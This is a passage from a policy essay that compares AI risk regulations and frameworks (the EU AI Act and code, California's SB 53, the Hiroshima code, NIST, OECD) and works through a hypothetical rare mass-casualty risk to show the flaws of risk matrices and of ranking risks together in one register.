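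Lawmakers have a reason not to set a number themselves. Schuett and colleagues considered it still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how anyone should set them. A premature figure could give official approval to a threshold that is too lax. The same uncertainty is a reason to let a regulator question and tighten companies' thresholds as evidence accumulates, and the EU comes much closer to this than California. The Commission can contest a provider's claim that its model's risks are acceptable. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework, but cannot penalise it for having a weak one. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

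Anthropic, which supported SB 53 and the EU code, argues that transparency alone is not enough against the most serious risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control. That is a fair judgement of SB 53, even though the act regulates Anthropic.

### The five tests applied to each instrument

| Test | Hiroshima code | AI Act and EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Named category | Narrow pass | Pass | Pass |
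| 2. Protection from a low rank | Fail | Pass, with a weakness | Partial |
| 3. Outside limit | Fail | Partial | Fail |
| 4. Stop rule | Weak pass | Pass | Fail |
| 5. Outside scrutiny | Partial | Pass | Pass |

On the second test, the EU code has an advantage over any ranking, because a signatory decides on each specified risk separately and does not have to weigh a pandemic against a privacy breach. But the signatory also estimates probability, and might accept a severe risk because it seems remote, though it would at least have to justify this to the AI Office. SB 53 likewise keeps catastrophic risk apart from a company's other risks, but only if the risk is "material". A developer could argue that the risk of a very unlikely pandemic is not material, and California has not said how probable a risk must be to count.

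The EU only partly meets the third test because it has no common limit that every developer must observe. The Commission's power to act against a model still goes further than anything in the general frameworks.

The Hiroshima code's stop rule is in its introduction, where the G7 tells organisations not to develop or deploy AI in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. Developers can avoid the rule by judging a risk to be less than "substantial", as they can with the Berkeley profile's "substantial probability", and nobody enforces it. SB 53 has no stop rule, but if a developer writes one into its framework, the state can penalise the developer for ignoring it. This gives the promise more force than it would have in a voluntary policy, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to leave such promises out.

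Under the EU code, the AI Office sees more than the public does, since signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Californians can read a large developer's framework, except for any passages the developer removes to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. Under the Hiroshima framework, anyone can read a company's full answers, but the company alone decides how much to put in them.

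## One rare disaster put through every framework

An invented example can show what the nine frameworks would mean in practice. A developer sells access to a powerful general-purpose model. It estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone will use the model in an attack that kills a million people. Banks also use the model to assess loan applications. The developer estimates an 80% chance each year that a faulty update will cause banks to wrongly refuse loans to 20,000 people, costing them an average of $5,000 each.

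The first figure is a guess, but a plausible one to discuss. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use the same number in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* when they explain that a company releasing a model may accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon.

### Three rankings of the same two harms

Many companies rank risks with a matrix, a grid that combines a score for likelihood with a score for severity. Suppose the developer uses this one:

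| Score | Likelihood in a year | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Inconvenience |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Small losses to a few people |
| 3 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Substantial financial losses to many people |
| 4 | 1 in 10 to 9 in 10 | Severe injuries or up to 100 deaths |
| 5 | Above 9 in 10 | More than 100 deaths |

The attack scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the loan refusals score 4 × 3 = 12, so the refusals come first. If the developer ranks by severity alone, the attack comes first.

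A third method compares expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the actual damage. The attack has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, and the faulty update has an expected cost of $80 million a year. Comparing the two requires putting a price on a death. At $10 million per death, the attack's expected cost is $1 billion a year, more than twelve times that of the faulty update.

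Ten million dollars per life is lower than the US Department of Transportation's figure, which is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Such figures reflect what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. They leave out much of what a society would lose if a million people died at once, so the true gap is probably wider.

### The faults of risk matrices

The matrix fails here partly because its scores are ranks. A severity of 5 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily five-thirds as bad, so the product of two ranks has no clear meaning. The severity scale also stops at 5. If 100 deaths scored 5, a million deaths would have to score 50,000 to stay in proportion.

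These faults are common to risk matrices. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. When the more severe hazards are less frequent, as with the attack and the loan refusals, a matrix can be "worse than useless" because its rankings may be worse than random. Cox's result concerns the matrix itself. A sensible manager might overrule it on seeing a million deaths ranked fifth or lower, but companies adopt scoring systems partly so that managers do not have to.

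*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the ranks with real quantities and probability distributions. A simpler fix is to write each estimate as a power of ten and add the exponents. A million deaths is 10⁶ and a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is 10⁻⁴, so the score is 6 − 4 = 2, or 10² = 100 expected deaths a year. An accident with a 1 in 10 yearly chance of killing ten people would score 1 − 1 = 0, or one expected death a year. This scale has no upper limit, and it ranks the two events correctly if the estimates are right.

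The EU code of practice still allows risk matrices. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the code's examples include a matrix entry combining an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. A matrix does less harm here than in an ordinary risk register, because signatories judge each specified risk separately.

### If the estimate is a hundred times too high or too low

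Engineers have estimated the chance of unprecedented accidents before. In a 1975 study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke reactor failures into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, take inspiration from that study but warn that the method assumes people can identify most ways of failing in advance. This assumption holds much better for a reactor than for a general-purpose model.

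The developer in the example might have reached its figure of 1 in 10,000 by multiplying four probabilities, each of which it estimated at 1 in 10. These are the probabilities that a capable group attempts such an attack in a given year, that the group chooses this model, that it gets past the safeguards, and that the attack succeeds because of the model's help. If each estimate were too low by a factor of a little over three, the product would be too low by a factor of 100.

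| Annual chance of the attack | Matrix score | Expected deaths a year | Expected cost to society a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 10,000 | $100 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 100 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 1 | $10 million |

The matrix ranks the attack above the loan refusals only when the attack's chance reaches 1 in 100 a year, which means an expected 10,000 deaths a year. Below 1 in 1,000 the score stops changing, so the developer could make the attack a hundred times less likely without lowering its score. A manager judged by that score would have no reason to pay for the improvement.

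Ranking by expected cost also depends heavily on the guessed probability. The attack falls below the loan refusals once its chance drops under 1 in 125,000, which is well within the range of error. Only ranking by severity gives the same order throughout that range. This is a great advantage when nobody knows the probability, but the order would stay the same even if the attack had a one in a trillion chance.

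Existing rules do little to narrow the range. Jackson and colleagues observe that the EU AI Act and SB 53 largely do not define how to assess risk, and that the EU code calls for "state of the art" methods even though experts have not agreed what those are. Two careful developers could therefore assess similar models and end up in different rows of the table.

Some disasters will not have a row in the developer's risk register. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts cannot assign probabilities to many possible catastrophes mainly because they have not anticipated them. It proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group estimate their likelihood and damage, as an insurer's underwriters would. Keeping the groups apart should make it harder for a vivid story to inflate the estimate. The process would give the developer scenarios and estimates to enter in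 the register, though the estimates would still be uncertain.

### Private and social loss

Suppose the developer is worth $500 billion. An attack could wipe out that value but no more, so the owners' expected loss is at most about $50 million a year. Society's expected loss is $1 billion, 20 times as much.

The difference affects which safeguards the developer buys. A filter that halved the chance of the attack would be worth up to $25 million a year to the owners and $500 million a year to everyone. If it cost $100 million a year, a developer that counted only its own losses would reject it, even if its estimates were perfect.

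A million deaths valued at $10 million each amount to a loss of $10 trillion, which is far larger than real companies' balance sheets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, or $131,000 for each of a million victims. Insurance would add at most about $20,000 per victim, because commercial cover for a single company is limited to about $20 billion, according to Trout (2025) in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*.

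In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus counts these harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. A prospectus is meant to tell investors about risks to the company, so the omission is not evidence of concealment. But it does show how a company can describe a catastrophe at length without estimating what other people would lose.

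Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harms to everyone else. Chakravorti's model for it is a register of 103 AI risks that prioritizes severe harms and identifies who was harmed. The register draws on investigations, court cases, and media and technical reports, which cover wrongful loan refusals better than an attack that has never happened, so a public statement would also need forecasts.

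Trout expected to find that limited liability was the main reason developers take too much risk, but concluded that other pressures matter at least as much, including the race for market share, overconfident founders and the fact that rivals benefit from a company's safety research. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against an accident. This is a good reason not to rely on compensation alone, but the gap in the example is no less important, because Trout's analysis stops at $20 billion and no developer could pay $10 trillion.

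### Ten developers and no common total

If ten developers each ran the same risk independently, each company's risk register would still show 1 in 10,000 a year, but the chance of at least one attack would be about 1 in 1,000 a year and 3% over 30 years. The expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year.

The developers' risks might not be independent, since they could all use similar filters with the same flaw. Attacks would then tend to happen together. The chance of at least one attack would be lower than 3%, but the expected number of deaths would be the same.

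Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, and that the baseline is sometimes a competitor's model. A developer could then reason that its model adds almost no risk because attackers can already use an equally capable one. If all ten developers did this, the risks in their registers would add up to almost nothing, while the combined risk remained at 1 in 1,000 a year. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can let the absolute level of risk rise undetected.

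NIST's 2021 concept paper, which Barrett and colleagues quote, already called for emphasis on "managing the aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects". A single company cannot add up these risks for its whole industry. The EU's AI Office is better placed to do so because it receives reports from several developers.

Limits borrowed from other industries need care for a related reason. British nuclear regulators consider the risk from a plant broadly acceptable if a member of the public has less than a 1 in a million chance of being killed by it each year. If the risk of being among the attack's million victims were spread evenly across the world's population, each person's annual risk of death from this developer would be about 1 in 80 million, well below that limit.

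A limit for catastrophes therefore has to count deaths together. Britain's regulator of hazardous industrial sites, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recognises this to some extent. Its *COMAH Safety Reports* cites guidance that decisions on whether a precaution costs too much should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which has separate diagrams for risks to individuals and to society, describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risk.

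### What each framework would require

The table covers a hypothetical developer that follows all the voluntary documents, has signed the EU code and is large enough for SB 53's heavier duties to apply. The numbered columns show the results of the five tests: a named category, protection from a low rank, an outside limit, a stop rule and outside scrutiny. A weak pass means the text meets the test but leaves an important judgement to the company.

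| Framework | What the developer would have to do about the attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN principles, read with the guide | Put it ahead of the loan refusals, take steps to prevent it and report on them | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Weak pass |
| OECD guidance, 2018 | Give severity the most weight in ranking it, but match the effort to likelihood too | Fail | Partial | Fail | Fail | Weak pass |
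| NIST AI RMF | Document it, and cease work if it judges that a catastrophic risk is present | Narrow fail | Partial | Fail | Weak pass | Partial |
| Berkeley profile | Record it with or without a number, set thresholds, and stop if the probability is "substantial" | Pass | Fail | Fail | Weak pass | Pass |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess it against its own criteria and have a manager accept what remains | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Partial |
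| OECD guidance, 2026 | Monitor it alongside the loan refusals and respond to whichever it considers more significant | Narrow fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Weak pass |
| Hiroshima code | Look for it, and hold back the model if the risk is "substantial" | Narrow pass | Fail | Fail | Weak pass | Partial |
| AI Act and EU code | Assess it separately, proceed only if the risk is acceptable, and justify that to the AI Office | Pass | Weak pass | Partial | Pass | Pass |
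| SB 53 | Publish and follow its own thresholds, and disclose summaries of its assessments | Pass | Partial | Fail | Fail | Pass |

No framework gives a number to compare with 1 in 10,000. Several would let the developer treat the attack as too unlikely to act on, and only the AI Act would let a regulator disagree and restrict the model.

The OECD's 2026 guidance discusses almost exactly this pair of risks. The developer could follow it by monitoring the risk of an attack and spending this year's budget on the risk from loans.

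### One system or two

Integration has advantages for this developer. The directors who set its budgets already read the enterprise risk register, and might never see a safety team's separate list. A single register also gives auditors one trail to follow, and its readers can see when the same hurried update process threatens both the lending product and the filter against attackers.

Putting both problems on one list also protects the loan applicants, who will almost certainly be harmed within a few years. A developer preoccupied with the attack could otherwise put off helping them indefinitely. The two problems also need different specialists, so work on one doesn't have to take staff from the other.

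But a company that puts risks in the same list may be tempted to trade them against each other. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle under which a company may accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Suppose the developer fixes its update process and cuts the likelihood score for the loan refusals from 4 to 1. The total of the two scores in its register then falls from 17 to 8. The company looks much safer to its directors, although the attack is as likely as before. Ziosi and colleagues consider it unresolved whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. It should when the risk is a possible million deaths, because the people saved from a bad lending decision cannot compensate the people killed.

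The case for a separate track rests on the example's three failures. The matrix cannot represent the size of the attack, the probability estimate could be 100 times too high or too low, and outsiders bear about 95% of the expected loss. A better scale would fix only the problem of size. A limit set from outside would address the loss to outsiders, and basing decisions on a model's tested capabilities would make them less dependent on the probability estimate.

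Separate treatment also has weaknesses. Capability thresholds are a stand-in for risk, and Ziosi and colleagues note that they often neglect outside conditions such as the number of attackers. Some companies halt release or development when a model reaches a threshold, while others add safeguards. Many leave out a safety margin.

There is also a serious argument against stopping at all. If the model sped up medical research enough to save 500 lives a year, it would save five times as many people as the attack would kill on average, so a developer could fairly say that a strict stop rule would lead to more deaths. However, if the attack were 100 times more likely than estimated, expected deaths would be 20 times the lives saved, and the developer has a financial interest in believing the lower figure. The argument shows that the right limit is above zero, but not that the developer should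 choose it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to do so.

### One register with a separate threshold

The two approaches can be combined. The developer would keep a single register, in which the attack has an owner, a budget and a review date like any other risk. But the developer would not give a matrix score to any event that could kill more than a set number of people. It would compare the event with a fixed limit instead, and could not offset it against improvements elsewhere.

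Suppose a regulator capped the whole industry's risk of an attack this large at 1 in 100,000 a year. Split equally among ten developers, that allows each of them 1 in a million. The risk from the developer in the example is 100 times its share. To comply, it would have to cut the chance that attackers get past its safeguards, one of the four steps in its estimate, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, or remove the dangerous capability from the model.

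Nobody could verify such small probabilities directly. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a risk limit to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on those thresholds. For example, the regulator and the developer might agree that work stops if novices using the model complete more than a certain share of a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure. The stop rule would then depend on a test that outsiders can repeat. While the model was below the threshold, the developer could decide on further safeguards in its ordinary budget, provided it counted the loss to society.

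Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, so someone independent would have to check the link between the limit and the test. The limit also has to cover every developer. If only one of the ten stopped work, the combined chance of an attack would fall from about 10 in 10,000 a year to 9 in 10,000, or by less if attackers switched to another company's model.
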